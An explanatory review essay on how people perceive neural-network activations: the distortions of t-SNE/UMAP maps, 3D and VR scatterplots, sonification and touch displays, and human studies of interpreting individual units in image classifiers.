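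t-SNE can misrepresent even the clusters in data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* cites 2021 experiments in which t-SNE failed to show the clusters in some well-clustered real datasets, even with reasonable settings. t-SNE can also split gradual variation into separate clusters, as it did when De Bodt and colleagues mapped brain tissue at different stages of growth. In their maps of human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Activations that change gradually, perhaps with how certain the model is, could likewise look like a few distinct states.

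### The dispute in genomics

Biologists have argued about these maps more than anyone else. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many thousands of cells, and routinely use t-SNE or UMAP to look for cell types. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued in 2023 that the maps were too unreliable even for exploring data, and derisively compared them to art. To make the point, they built a method that arranged the cells in the shape of an elephant, and reported that it did about as well as the standard maps by their measures.

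Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak replied in 2024 that these were the wrong measures. They agreed that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances. But when they measured whether cells stayed near their original neighbours and near other cells of the same type, the standard maps did much better than the elephant. The statistician Rafael Irizarry takes a middle position in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024), calling UMAP a powerful tool for exploration but warning that people who do not understand how it works can easily misinterpret the plots.

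De Bodt and colleagues also defend the maps as tools for exploration. Kobak co-wrote their review, so it isn't neutral, but it gives examples of useful discoveries. Maps have revealed a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, as well as duplicated samples and incorrect labels that nobody was looking for. De Bodt and colleagues say that a flat map should never support a definitive scientific statement, and that researchers should test anything they notice on the original data. They add that clustering software has attracted less criticism even though it arguably distorts data more, by forcing every point into a category.

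The defence is convincing as long as somebody tests what the map suggests. An analyst who sees a false cluster of activations may lose an afternoon checking it in all 4,096 dimensions, but without that check they may publish a false result. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that people in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use the maps to confirm hypotheses as well as to find them. PCA was much more common in these fields than t-SNE or UMAP.

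Even researchers in visual analytics, the study of interactive tools for exploring data, often misuse dimension reduction. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers from the field that used it, and found t-SNE in 75 and UMAP in 31. Researchers often used both for tasks they do not suit, such as comparing the distances between clusters, and more than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern continued after widely read guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019. Around half the uses of PCA and MDS were also at least partly unsuitable. The review counted mismatches between method and task, so some of the papers' conclusions may still have been right.

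Tools for studying AI models have relied heavily on the same maps. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), a review of visualization tools for machine learning, found that 16 papers, or 31%, used t-SNE or similar methods, and 12 used other kinds of dimension reduction. Only two papers seemed to acknowledge that these maps can be misleading.

### How people choose and read the maps

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use the methods regularly. Eight had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP to get a map that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated groups, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticize an alternative. One had followed an adviser's recommendation without checking it. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common these habits are, but when someone chooses settings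 until the clusters separate, the separation is poor evidence that the data contains distinct groups.

People also seem to prefer separated clusters when they are only choosing between finished maps. *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that practitioners favoured eye-catching maps over ones that represented the data faithfully. The bias was stronger when colours marked the labels and when people had less time to look. Both conditions are common in interpretability. Researchers often colour activations by the property they hope to find, such as whether a prompt was harmful, and readers may look at the figure for only a few seconds. Colour can also reveal an unexpected cause of a cluster, such as which batch the samples came from, so De Bodt and colleagues recommend colouring points by several attributes.

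*DumbleDR* (2021) also studied which maps people prefer. Jeon and colleagues cite it, along with work by Doh and colleagues, as evidence that clear separation between clusters is a key reason people prefer a map. But De Bodt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which novices preferred maps with gradual structure, while experts preferred gradual or clustered maps depending on the dataset. The novices' preference does not fully fit a general preference for clusters. The studies used different data and questions, so the preference for clusters may depend on what people are looking at and why.

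Software that scores the maps could help people resist an attractive but inaccurate one. One common score is the proportion of each point's ten nearest neighbours that are still among its ten nearest on the map. *Necessary but not Sufficient* found that low scores usually identify poor maps, but that a high score does not guarantee a good one. Analysts can therefore use the scores to reject maps, but they still need to check any pattern they find in a map that scores well.

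Fewer studies have measured how accurately people read the maps. In a 2021 study by Jiazhi Xia and others, described by Jeon and colleagues, people identified clusters and outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, but compared distances between clusters more accurately with PCA. These results match what the mathematics predicts and suggest that people can read the structure a map preserves when the map suits the question.

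De Bodt and colleagues say that user studies have been "relatively rare" and call for larger ones in which people explore data with a specific goal. Interpretability researchers could run such a study by planting a known feature in a set of activations, then counting how often people find it on a map and how often they report a cluster that isn't there.

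## Does a third dimension or a virtual-reality headset show more?

Adding a third axis gives a plot of 4,096-dimensional data more room, and most dimension-reduction methods can place points in three dimensions as easily as in two. An analyst can rotate the cloud on a monitor or walk around it wearing a virtual-reality (VR) headset. But near points hide far ones, and perspective distorts distances. Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether the extra room outweighs these drawbacks.

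### Three dimensions on an ordinary screen

*Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* (Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory, 2013) compared flat scatterplots, 3D scatterplots that the viewer could rotate, and scatterplot matrices. The researchers reduced the dimensions of 75 datasets with up to four methods each, including PCA and t-SNE, which gave 816 displays. Colours marked the known classes of points. Two trained coders, one of them Sedlmair, each spent about 80 hours rating how well every class was separated from the others, on a scale from 1 to 5.

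Two coders is a small sample, but a pilot study had shown that the results depended much more on the dataset than on the coder. The two also agreed closely in their ratings, even though one tended to prefer 3D plots and the other preferred flat plots and matrices.

With the best of the four reduction methods, a flat plot was good enough for 63 of the 75 datasets. A matrix showed at least one class notably better in six, and interactive 3D did so in none. No display separated the classes in the other six. For an analyst who used only PCA, 3D would have helped in three datasets. The researchers had designed 24 of the datasets to suit 3D, with classes so entangled that PCA could not fully separate them in a flat plot, but t-SNE separated many of these in a flat plot. An analyst whose flat plot shows nothing should therefore try another reduction method before adding a third dimension.

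The scoring gave 3D credit only where it beat both alternatives. Sedlmair and colleagues justified this by the time it takes to rotate a plot, but they relied on earlier experiments for this and did not measure the time themselves. In one of those experiments, by Westerman and Cribbin, people searched a flat plot at least as well as a 3D one, even when the flat plot captured only 50 to 70% as much of the variance.

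A 3D plot might fail because it preserves little extra structure or because people can't see the structure it preserves. Tian, Zhai and colleagues (2021) tested the first possibility in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of 2D and 3D Projection Techniques*. They ran 29 methods on eight datasets in two and three dimensions, and scored each result from 0 to 1 on three measures. On average, the third dimension raised the score by 0.05 for avoiding false neighbours, 0.02 for keeping true neighbours and 0.03 for preserving the order of distances. The gain was negligible for t-SNE and UMAP, which were among the best methods. Seven of the datasets had 30 dimensions or fewer, which should have made them easy cases for 3D. The eighth, a collection of texts with 1,000 dimensions, followed the same pattern.

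Four visualization experts compared 192 pairs of flat and 3D plots, with colours showing which variable best explained each region. They dismissed 43 pairs as hard to understand and rated the two versions equally good in about 80% of the rest. In the remaining 20%, their preferences split roughly evenly between flat and 3D. One expert said most of the ties would go to the flat plot if the effort of rotating the 3D one counted. The experts found some cases where 3D revealed a group of points that the flat plot had squashed into its neighbours, though only from some angles. t-SNE plots were consistently clearer when flat, because in 3D the method could spread the points over something like the surface of a ball, with more points hidden inside.

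### What a headset adds

A monitor displays a 3D plot as a flat picture, so the viewer has to work out depth from rotation, shading and which points hide others. A headset also gives each eye a slightly different image and updates the view as the head moves.

*The Impact of Immersion on Cluster Identification Tasks* (Kraus, Weiler and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the best results for headsets. Eighteen people looked for clusters among 1,000 or 3,000 randomly scattered points. On a monitor, they used a scatterplot matrix and a rotatable 3D plot. In a headset, they used a metre-wide 3D plot on a virtual table and a room-sized plot they could walk through. The median share of clusters missed was 16.7% with the matrix, 14.3% with the 3D plot on a monitor, and zero with either headset display. The matrix was significantly worse than each of the other three.

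These data had only three dimensions, so the 3D displays left nothing out. The matrix split them into separate panels that people had to match up mentally. People could not interact with the matrix, and two-thirds of them had little or no experience with matrices. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured 3D, and say that a matrix would have done better with more than three dimensions. They didn't use PCA to make a single flat plot because it could make clusters vanish, and in their example two of six were hardly recognizable.

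The tasks differed too. Sedlmair's coders checked whether classes already marked by colour were separate, whereas Kraus's participants had to find unmarked clusters in noise. Two clusters that overlap on a flat plot may look like one unless colour distinguishes them. An analyst searching activations for an unknown feature, like Kraus's participants, has no colours to mark the clusters, which is an argument for 3D if three dimensions capture the feature.

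*Immersive Analytics of Dimensionally-Reduced Data Scatterplots* (Wagner Filho, Rey and colleagues, 2017) tested a headset on data with far more dimensions. Each point was a member of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, and each dimension was one of several hundred votes. PCA reduced these to two or three dimensions. Twenty people used a flat plot, a 3D plot on a monitor and a 3D plot in a headset. They had to find the deputy closest to a given one, the party closest to a deputy and the member furthest from a party's official position. They also had to say which of two parties had the more loyal members.

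The researchers measured errors in two ways. Measured by distances in the three dimensions that the headset displayed, the headset clearly beat the flat plot on the first three tasks. In finding the closest deputy, the average error in the virtual space was 1.26 metres with the flat plot, 0.55 with 3D on a monitor and 0.16 with the headset. Measured by distances across all the votes, the headset was significantly better only at finding the closest party, and the differences in finding the closest deputy could easily have been due to chance.

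The second measure matters more for studying activations. The headset helped people read the three displayed dimensions, but those dimensions often did not show which deputies voted alike. The first measure was also unfair to the flat plot because it tested people on a third dimension that the plot did not show. Much of the conflict between studies comes from this difference in what counts as the right answer.

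### Neural networks in virtual reality

3D views are already common in machine learning. Tian and colleagues noted in 2021 that TensorFlow's embedding projector, a widely known tool for plotting a network's internal representations, opened in 3D by default. Some developers have also built VR displays of the networks themselves. In AIive, which Zhuoyue Lyu, Jiannan Li and Bo Wang presented in 2021, users adjust a neural network with virtual hands and hear its accuracy and error as sound. Lyu and colleagues described it as an artistic and intuitive way to represent AI. It may be a good way to interest people in neural networks, but that is not evidence that they understand a network better afterwards.

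Yang, Tompkin and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Cue Effects on a Classification Accuracy Estimation Task in Immersive Scatterplots*, came closer to testing understanding. They recorded the outputs of the last hidden layer in two neural networks at different stages of training. One network answered questions about short texts and the other classified photographs. They used t-SNE to map the outputs from each stage in two or three dimensions, and coloured the points by their correct class. A well-trained network produces separate groups of a single colour, and a poor one produces a jumble. Thirty-two people with some background in machine learning viewed the maps on a monitor and in a headset, and estimated the percentage of cases the network classified correctly.

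Switching from a monitor to a headset made almost no difference to the size of people's errors. Switching from a flat map to a 3D one probably made errors slightly larger, by 11%, although the plausible range ran from 4% smaller to 28% larger. Movement helped most, with errors 13% smaller when people could rotate the plot or move around it than when it stayed still. The flat maps never moved, so this shows only that a 3D plot is easier to read from several angles, which people can get by dragging a mouse.

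More depth cues did not always help. Perspective makes distant points look smaller. Because people tend to group things that look alike, these size differences may have made it harder to see points of the same colour as one group. Yang and colleagues suspect that cues can also conflict. For example, their shading made distant points darker, but small points were not always dark.

Estimating accuracy from a picture is an artificial task, because whoever ran the network could calculate its accuracy exactly. The task tests whether people can read the display, but not whether they know what the network has learned or why it makes a particular mistake. A stronger test would compare how well people predict the network's outputs after viewing it in a headset or on a flat screen.

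### Accuracy, speed and enjoyment

People often like headsets more than their results justify. The three studies that compared a headset with a monitor had different winners for accuracy, speed and preference:

| Study | Accuracy | Speed | What people liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus and colleagues | Headset best, matrix worst | 3D on a monitor had the lowest average time, but no two displays differed significantly | Half preferred the virtual table, and nobody preferred the matrix |
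| Wagner Filho and colleagues | On the full data, headset better at one task | Flat plot always quickest | 85% found the headset more engaging, but the flat plot scored highest for usability |
| Yang and colleagues | No clear difference | Headset took about 45% longer | 12 of 32 called VR distracting or uncomfortable, and 12 called it helpful or entertaining |

Some of the extra time in Yang's study came from a fault that occasionally made the headset's screen flash. Walking and looking around also take time. In Kraus's study, people walked an average of 32 metres inside the room-sized plot, about twice as far as around the virtual table, without finding more clusters. Half the participants complained that they lost the overview when they stood inside the data.

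People's confidence in a display was not a reliable sign of how well it worked either. In Wagner Filho's study, 55% of people thought the headset was the most accurate display, but on the full data it had a clear advantage in only one task. A quarter of them felt considerably worse after using it, while a fifth said their mental state had improved.

Newer systems seem more comfortable. Derksen, Diekel and colleagues (2026), in *SPLOCIS*, tested a VR system in which users choose 3D scatterplots by selecting from flat ones on the walls and floor. Thirty-three people sat on a swivel chair and searched for plots with particular variables, correlations, clusters or outliers. They chose correctly 94% of the time and took 43 seconds on average. Outliers were hardest to find, with 87% correct in 74 seconds. Most sickness ratings were zero out of 20. On a standard questionnaire, the system scored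 among the top 10% of products for novelty and stimulation, but below average for how easy it was to understand.

The Dortmund study didn't compare the headset with a monitor, so it can't show that the headset helped. Its datasets were also small, with five variables and 40 points each. Derksen and colleagues cite other work in favour of 3D, including an experiment by Gracia and others in which people judged distances more accurately in three dimensions but worked faster in two. They also describe VirtualDesk, a later design by Wagner Filho's group that puts the data within arm's reach of a seated user. They say it matched or beat an equivalent desktop display on every task and took little or no extra time. People may therefore have been slower with earlier headsets partly because they had to travel through the data.

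### One more dimension out of thousands

In a PCA plot, the third direction never accounts for more variance than the second. The first two directions accounted for 6.6% of the variance in the Wikipedia paragraphs that de Bodt and colleagues mapped, so a third could have added at most 3.3 percentage points. A 3D view would still have left out at least 90% of the variance. t-SNE and UMAP have no such simple limit, but Tian and colleagues found a negligible gain for these methods.

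Plotting the raw numbers three at a time helps even less. For a feature spread equally over all 4,096 numbers, the visible share of a change's length rises only from about 2.2% to 2.7%. There are also many more plots to look at:

4,096 × 4,095 × 4,094 ÷ 6 = 11,444,858,880 possible 3D plots

At one a second, this would take more than 360 years, compared with 97 days for all the flat ones.

A third axis is most useful after someone has narrowed the data down. Suppose a researcher has found three directions in a model's activations that together represent some quantity, and the activations follow a curve that twists through all three. Any flat plot would hide part of the twist, but rotating a three-dimensional plot would show all of it. Kraus's results suggest that people would read such a plot well, and perhaps better in a headset. But a headset does not help the researcher find those three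 directions among thousands.

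## Can sound or touch carry what the eye cannot?

People read a plot only with their eyes, even in a headset. Sonification turns data into non-speech sound, as a Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks. A tactile display presents data as vibrations or small electric currents on the skin. An analyst who could hear or feel some activations while looking at others might notice more of them. But the senses share attention and memory, so adding sound or touch helps only if it makes some pattern easier to notice than it would be on a screen.

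Few researchers have tried using sound or touch to convey the internals of neural networks. Schuller, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems explain their decisions through sound. They argued that people take in large amounts of information better by ear than by eye, but reported no experiment. They called sound "totally unexplored" in explainable AI, although two small experiments had already tried something similar.

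### Listening to a skin-cancer classifier

In *Hearing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Winters, Kalra and Walker sonified a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its second-to-last layer has 1,024 units, whose activations the network combines to classify the photograph. The researchers turned these activations into sound in three ways: playing them raw, reducing them to a single number, and summarising them in fewer than 20 clusters. On average, seven untrained listeners were best at telling malignant lesions from benign ones with the single number. A dermatologist preferred the clusters, which retain more of the layer's information.

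A single number that separates malignant from benign lesions is close to the network's diagnosis. The listeners may therefore have shown only that people can hear an answer they could also have read on a screen. The dermatologist's preference is one person's opinion, and in the headset studies, how much people liked a display was a poor guide to how well it worked.

Walker, Rehg and colleagues (2019), in *Dermoscopy diagnosis of cancerous lesions utilizing dual deep learning algorithms*, used the clustered version in a clinic in Tel Aviv. The software gave each cluster its own pitch and used loudness, timbre and duration to signal malignancy. The researchers had hoped doctors would listen to lesions much as they listen to hearts with a stethoscope, but background noise made this awkward, so they made listening optional. Instead, a second neural network analysed the sounds, and a person inspected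 spectrograms, which are pictures of the pitches present at each moment.

The clinic supplied 63 lesions that a dermatologist had already sent for biopsy. The study counted 28 of them as cancers, including 14 atypical moles. The classifier alone caught half of the 28 and correctly cleared 32 of the 35 benign lesions. The person reading spectrograms caught 24 of the 28 but cleared only 69% of the benign lesions. Walker and colleagues credit sonification with the extra detections. But lowering the classifier's threshold can also catch more cancers while raising more false alarms, and the study did not test whether that would have worked as well.

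There are other reasons for caution. The reader called a lesion malignant if its spectrogram showed any sound above 3,000 Hz or at least four saw-tooth spikes. The researchers seem to have settled these rules after measuring the same 63 spectrograms. The software deliberately used a saw-tooth wave for lesions the classifier had judged malignant, so the reader was partly reading the classifier's verdict. Three of the researchers held shares in Bostel, which funded the study.

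### Faces as voices

Port, Kim and Patel (2020), in *Deep Sensory Substitution*, started from a network that turns a photograph of a face into 128 numbers. Its developers had trained it to give similar numbers to photographs of the same person and different numbers to photographs of different people, so the useful information is in the distances between faces. Port and colleagues trained a second network to turn each list of 128 numbers into a one-second sound with two properties. It had to resemble a clip from a collection of recorded English speech, and the distances between sounds had to match the distances between faces. For every pair of faces in a batch, the training penalised the difference:

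| face distance ÷ average face distance − sound distance ÷ average sound distance |

This value is zero when two sounds are as far apart, relative to the average, as the two faces. In one version, the researchers measured the distance between sounds on a scale that spaces pitches roughly as people hear them. In the other, they compared the sound waves directly.

The results sounded like garbled, noisy speech. Each listener received three reference sounds, each made from a photograph of a different person, and eight more sounds to match to them. Fifteen people each heard sounds from one of the two versions, and both groups matched 66.7% correctly, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Six others heard sounds from a baseline network that had learned to imitate speech without preserving distances, and they matched 56.7% correctly.

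These percentages can be converted into bits. Before hearing a sound, a listener faces three equally likely people, which is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Suppose that the listener's answer is right two-thirds of the time and that the errors are evenly spread, so that each of the other two people is the right one a sixth of the time. The uncertainty left after an answer is:

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − 2 × (1/6) log₂(1/6) = 1.25 bits

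The sound therefore conveyed 1.58 − 1.25, or about 0.33 bits. By the same calculation, the baseline conveyed about 0.16 bits. At 0.33 bits per sound, a listener would need more than 50 sounds to receive the 17.2 bits needed to pick one token from Qwen3-8B's vocabulary.

Port and colleagues' experiment was not designed to measure the most a person could hear in such sounds. Even a perfect score would have conveyed only 1.58 bits, because there were three choices. The listeners' only training was watching one short example, and nobody told them what "similar" meant. In an earlier round, seven unpaid volunteers scored 75%, or about 0.52 bits.

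Other features of the test made it easier. Listeners could replay the sounds, so getting a third of a bit from a one-second sound may have taken more than a second of listening. The researchers also threw out about 68% of the tests they generated because the three people's photographs did not form cleanly separate groups in the original numbers. This was reasonable for testing whether the sound preserved existing information, but real activations will often separate less cleanly.

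The lead over the baseline is also weak evidence. The six people in the baseline group gave 48 answers in total, so a lead of ten percentage points is about five answers, which chance could easily produce. The listeners clearly heard something, since even the baseline group did better than guessing, but the experiment can't establish how much preserving the distances helped them.

A computer did much better with the same sounds. For the version based on human hearing, a program that compared sounds by distance picked the same person as it did from the original numbers 99% of the time, even though it searched the whole test collection and people chose among only three. The information had survived the conversion into sound, and most of the loss occurred in the listener. Port and colleagues did not solve this by increasing the penalty that made the network follow the distances more strictly.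 As the penalty rose, the voices turned into a noisy chorus and then plain noise, which people found hard to tell apart. Designers of such displays therefore have to measure what people hear as well as what the signal contains.

### Hearing change over time

The clearest successes for sound involve patterns that unfold over time. In *The past, present, and promise of sonification* (2023), Bruce Walker, who worked on both skin-cancer studies, reviews evidence that people are especially good at hearing changes and rhythms and often react faster to sounds than to sights. Sound also works when people can't look at a display or are looking at something else. But most familiar examples convey very little information, such as a microwave's beep, which indicates only that the time is up.

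Seizures in newborns often have no visible signs, so doctors look for them in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *On sound-based interpretation of neonatal EEG* (Gómez, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) tested two ways of turning these recordings into sound. One raised the slow brain rhythms into the range of human hearing, and the other made the pitch rise and fall with the height of the EEG wave. Eleven people without expertise in EEG heard or saw six examples for each display and then judged ten recordings. They were right 69% of the time by eye, and when the sound played at ten times normal speed, 73% of the time with the first method and 76% with the second.

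Playing the sound faster probably helped because it made the fall in a seizure's pitch quick enough to notice. The main rhythm in a seizure typically falls by about 0.37 octaves a minute, for example from 6 cycles a second to 4.6. In a separate test, six people listened to gliding tones and said whether the pitch was rising or falling. Nearly all of their mistakes came when it changed by less than about 0.4 octaves a minute. A seizure played at normal speed is within this range, but at ten times the speed its pitch drops by 3.7 octaves a minute, which should be easy to hear.

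Sound's advantage over sight is less certain. Each display received 110 judgements, so a seven-point lead is about eight answers. Participants used the displays one after another, and if they all began with the visual one, practice may have helped them with the sounds. Gómez and colleagues report that scores across all eleven participants varied less by ear than by eye. They also compared people who did well by eye with those who did badly, and found a gap of more than 40 points by eye but less than 15 by ear. That comparison adds little, because dividing people by their visual scores would tend to produce a larger gap by eye anyway.

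Later work used AI to choose which parts of a recording listeners should spend more time on. In *A method for AI assisted human interpretation of neonatal EEG* (Gomez-Quintana, O'Shea and colleagues, 2022), a neural network estimates the probability of a seizure every second. The software plays the sound more slowly where the probability is high and faster elsewhere, so an hour of EEG takes about five seconds to hear. After hearing five examples, healthcare professionals listened to 79 recordings. They detected seizures about as accurately as experienced specialists who had read the full recordings, and more accurately than the network alone.

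A similar system could guide an analyst through a long record of a model's activations. It would depend on software that can already detect roughly the right patterns, because the analyst would hear very little of anything the software rated unimportant. The EEG listeners also knew what a seizure sounded like, whereas someone looking for an unfamiliar feature would have no example to listen for.

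People sometimes discover things by ear without knowing what to expect. Scientific American's *Our Ears Can Detect Cancer and Space Weather* describes how a researcher named Alexander listened to spacecraft measurements of the solar wind, the stream of particles from the sun, and heard a strong hum in the carbon data. Its pitch corresponded to a cycle of nearly 27 days, the time the sun takes to turn once. Enrico Landi, a space physicist, then realised that the ratio of two types of carbon ion changed along with the two types of solar wind. Listening works particularly well for repeating cycles, because a rhythm that is hard to see in a long, noisy graph becomes a steady tone when the data play fast enough.

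Text has an order too, so an analyst could turn one feature's strength into pitch and listen to how it changes across a long document. At 100 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens would take about 17 minutes. The listener might notice a repeating pattern or a gradual drift while reading something else. Neither of the experiments on model internals tested this, because each turned a single image into a single sound.

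### How many sounds at once?

An analyst would want to hear more than one feature at once, but sounds mix before they reach the ears, so the listener has to separate them. A loud sound can hide a quieter one of similar pitch. Sounds are also gone a moment later, whereas numbers on a screen can each have their own place and stay there while the viewer looks at another.

Schuller and colleagues argue that people are very good at interpreting complex sounds with overlapping rhythms and harmonies, and Walker cites research suggesting that people can monitor several streams of data by ear. But monitoring a mixture is easier than following each part of it. A concertgoer may immediately hear that something in the orchestra is wrong but not be able to say what each instrument was playing. Winters, Kalra and Walker recommended compressing data into a number of streams that a listener can comprehend,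 which is why they used fewer than 20 clusters for 1,024 units.

Gomez-Quintana and colleagues tried mixing 2, 8 and 18 EEG channels and chose eight after tests with five people. They placed each channel to the listener's left or right according to its position on the head. Listeners only had to say whether a seizure occurred anywhere, so the study is not evidence that people could follow eight unrelated features. Even if they could, one layer of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers per token, so an analyst would have to play the text 512 times to hear them all, eight at a time. Alexander had 20 to 30 measurements of the solar wind and seems to have gone through them one by one before he got to carbon.

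Sound may be more useful as a second way to present what is already on the screen. *M2EEG-VR* (Creed, Pampana and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 people, 16 with no EEG experience, on ten newborn EEG recordings in a virtual-reality headset. With both the visual display and sound, people judged an average of 7.6 recordings correctly, more than with either alone. The researchers call this result preliminary and ask for more controlled studies. It fits the older finding that people judge a value more accurately when size, brightness and hue all change together. In both cases, the added cues help people read the same information more reliably without giving them more of it.

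### Touch and training

People have long used touch as a substitute for other senses. Braille readers read whole books with their fingertips. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a camera to a grid of 400 vibrating points in the back of a chair, and blind people learned to recognise objects with it. BrainPort, a modern device described by Port and colleagues, uses a 20-by-20 grid of electrodes that rests on the tongue.

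Novich and Eagleman (2015), in *Using Space and Time to Encode Vibrotactile Information*, placed a grid of small motors on people's lower backs and asked them to identify vibration patterns. People did much better with patterns that swept across the skin over time than with ones that differed only in which motors vibrated. In a second experiment, people needed about 6 cm between two vibrations to tell them apart reliably, but the motors in the grid were only 2.5 cm apart. This suggests that sweeping patterns are easier to identify because people don't have to locate each motor separately.

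The 6 cm spacing leaves little room for activations. A grid with one motor for each of Qwen3-8B's 4,096 numbers would cover:

4,096 × 6 cm × 6 cm = 147,456 square centimetres

That is almost 15 square metres, several times the skin area of an adult. Fingertips and the tongue can distinguish much closer points, but they are small. BrainPort's 400 electrodes could show about a tenth of the numbers, even if users could feel each electrode separately. A vibrating belt or vest makes more sense for a few slowly changing values, or as an alarm for someone whose eyes and ears are busy.

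All these devices also take practice. The vOICe system, which Peter Meijer described in 1992, converts a greyscale picture into sound by giving each row of pixels a pitch and each column a moment in time, with brighter pixels sounding louder. The rule is easy to explain, but recognising a chair by ear is harder. Port and colleagues expect their own system to take users a long time to learn. They also describe a project by Viktor Tóth, who trained himself to identify 15 hand postures from sounds that a neural network had produced. He did better than chance, but a result from one person, who also designed the system, is weak evidence of how well others would do.

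Long practice could raise the 0.33 bits that Port's listeners received. Fluent listeners get about 13 bits per second from spoken English, which is also sound, after years of learning. For interpretability, though, the training has to remain useful. A blind person can use the same device all day, and familiar objects such as chairs keep their shape. An analyst who learned how one model's activations sound might have to start again with the next model, because training a new network from scratch generally gives its internal directions different meanings. A display based on stable, named concepts would avoid some of this relearning, but someone would first have to find those concepts.

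Practice may also work better if learners can act on what they sense. Bach-y-Rita's participants did better when they moved the camera themselves. Similarly, an analyst could change a prompt or strengthen a feature and listen to how the sound changes. Port's listeners had no such control. A fairer test of sonification would let people experiment with a model for several weeks, then measure how well they could predict its behaviour.

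### Would a brain implant be faster?

Zheng and Meister, who estimated that people act on about 10 bits per second, think that bypassing the senses with a brain implant would not help, because the person still couldn't use the extra data. For people who have lost their sight, they suggest describing the important objects and their locations in ordinary speech. They make a similar argument about movement. Most paralysed people can speak, and a few spoken words are enough to direct a robotic limb that can compute the detailed movements itself.

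Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes implants and has a financial interest in the question, disagrees with this argument's conclusion. But in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he concedes that a spoken description is probably more useful to a blind person than an implant that produces a hundred flashes of light. He also accepts that existing implants are fast enough if getting tasks done is all that matters.

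His main objection is that people want more from their senses than help with tasks. A blind parent may want to see their child's face, not just hear it described. Paralysed people may want to feel that they are moving a limb themselves instead of giving orders to a machine. These are good reasons to build implants for patients, but they don't suggest that an implant would make activations easier for an analyst to understand.

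Angle also argues that rich sensory data lets people quickly pick out what they need, even though they never attend to all of it, and this point does apply to analysts. A speed camera has to record a detailed image to capture a number plate of only a few characters. An analyst might similarly benefit from searching a detailed display for one important pattern. Sighted analysts already have plenty of capacity for this, since the optic nerve carries far more information than anyone can act on. If an implant delivered activations to the visual part of the brain, the analyst would still have to find the pattern and work out what it meant.

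## Can people tell what a single unit or feature responds to?

Whichever sense analysts use, they have to work out what a pattern of activity means. The simplest case is a single unit, a component inside a network that produces one number for each input. Researchers have tested people's ability to interpret units most thoroughly with networks that classify photographs, because a person can look at the photographs that strongly activate a unit and see what they have in common.

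### Choosing between two pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this without asking for written answers. A person sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very weakly. Between them are two new photographs, and the person picks the one they think activates the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

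The researchers wanted to check feature visualization, a popular technique in which software repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise a unit's activation. The result is a synthetic picture of what the unit supposedly responds to. Ten people took the test on 45 units of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images as a guide and 92% with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without any guide, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 units, participants again did better with photographs, and there was no significant difference between experts and lay people.

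These are best-case results, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range of responses. Borowski and colleagues also say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly and could not explain how the participants had done it.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the test on 767 units from nine models, with more than 1,900 people recruited online. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as a guide, people scored about 80% for every model, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. They scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images for every model on which the researchers tried both. The researchers did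 not try synthetic images for two of the newer models because there was no generally accepted way to make them for those models.

The researchers then made the test harder for two of the models by using new photographs that were slightly less extreme. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. People could recognise a unit's most extreme cases but had a much weaker idea of how it behaved in general.

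Feature visualization has improved since then. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small blinded study in which four people and two AI models rated images from a new method as clearer than those from two other methods. But a clear image doesn't necessarily help people predict what else will activate the feature, which is what Borowski's test measures.

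### Replacing the people

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, instead used software that measures how similar each new photograph is to the two sets of reference images. The software's scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. It also predicted which untested units people would find easiest and hardest, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

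The software then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet scored highest for readability. More accurate classifiers tended to have units that were harder to read, with a correlation of about −0.5 between accuracy and readability.

The software succeeds by comparing pictures, without any description of the unit, so people may also be choosing by general resemblance without knowing what the unit responds to. A high score also doesn't mean that a network has learned much. When the researchers followed one network through training, its score peaked after the first of 100 passes through the data and fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replace them with more complex ones.

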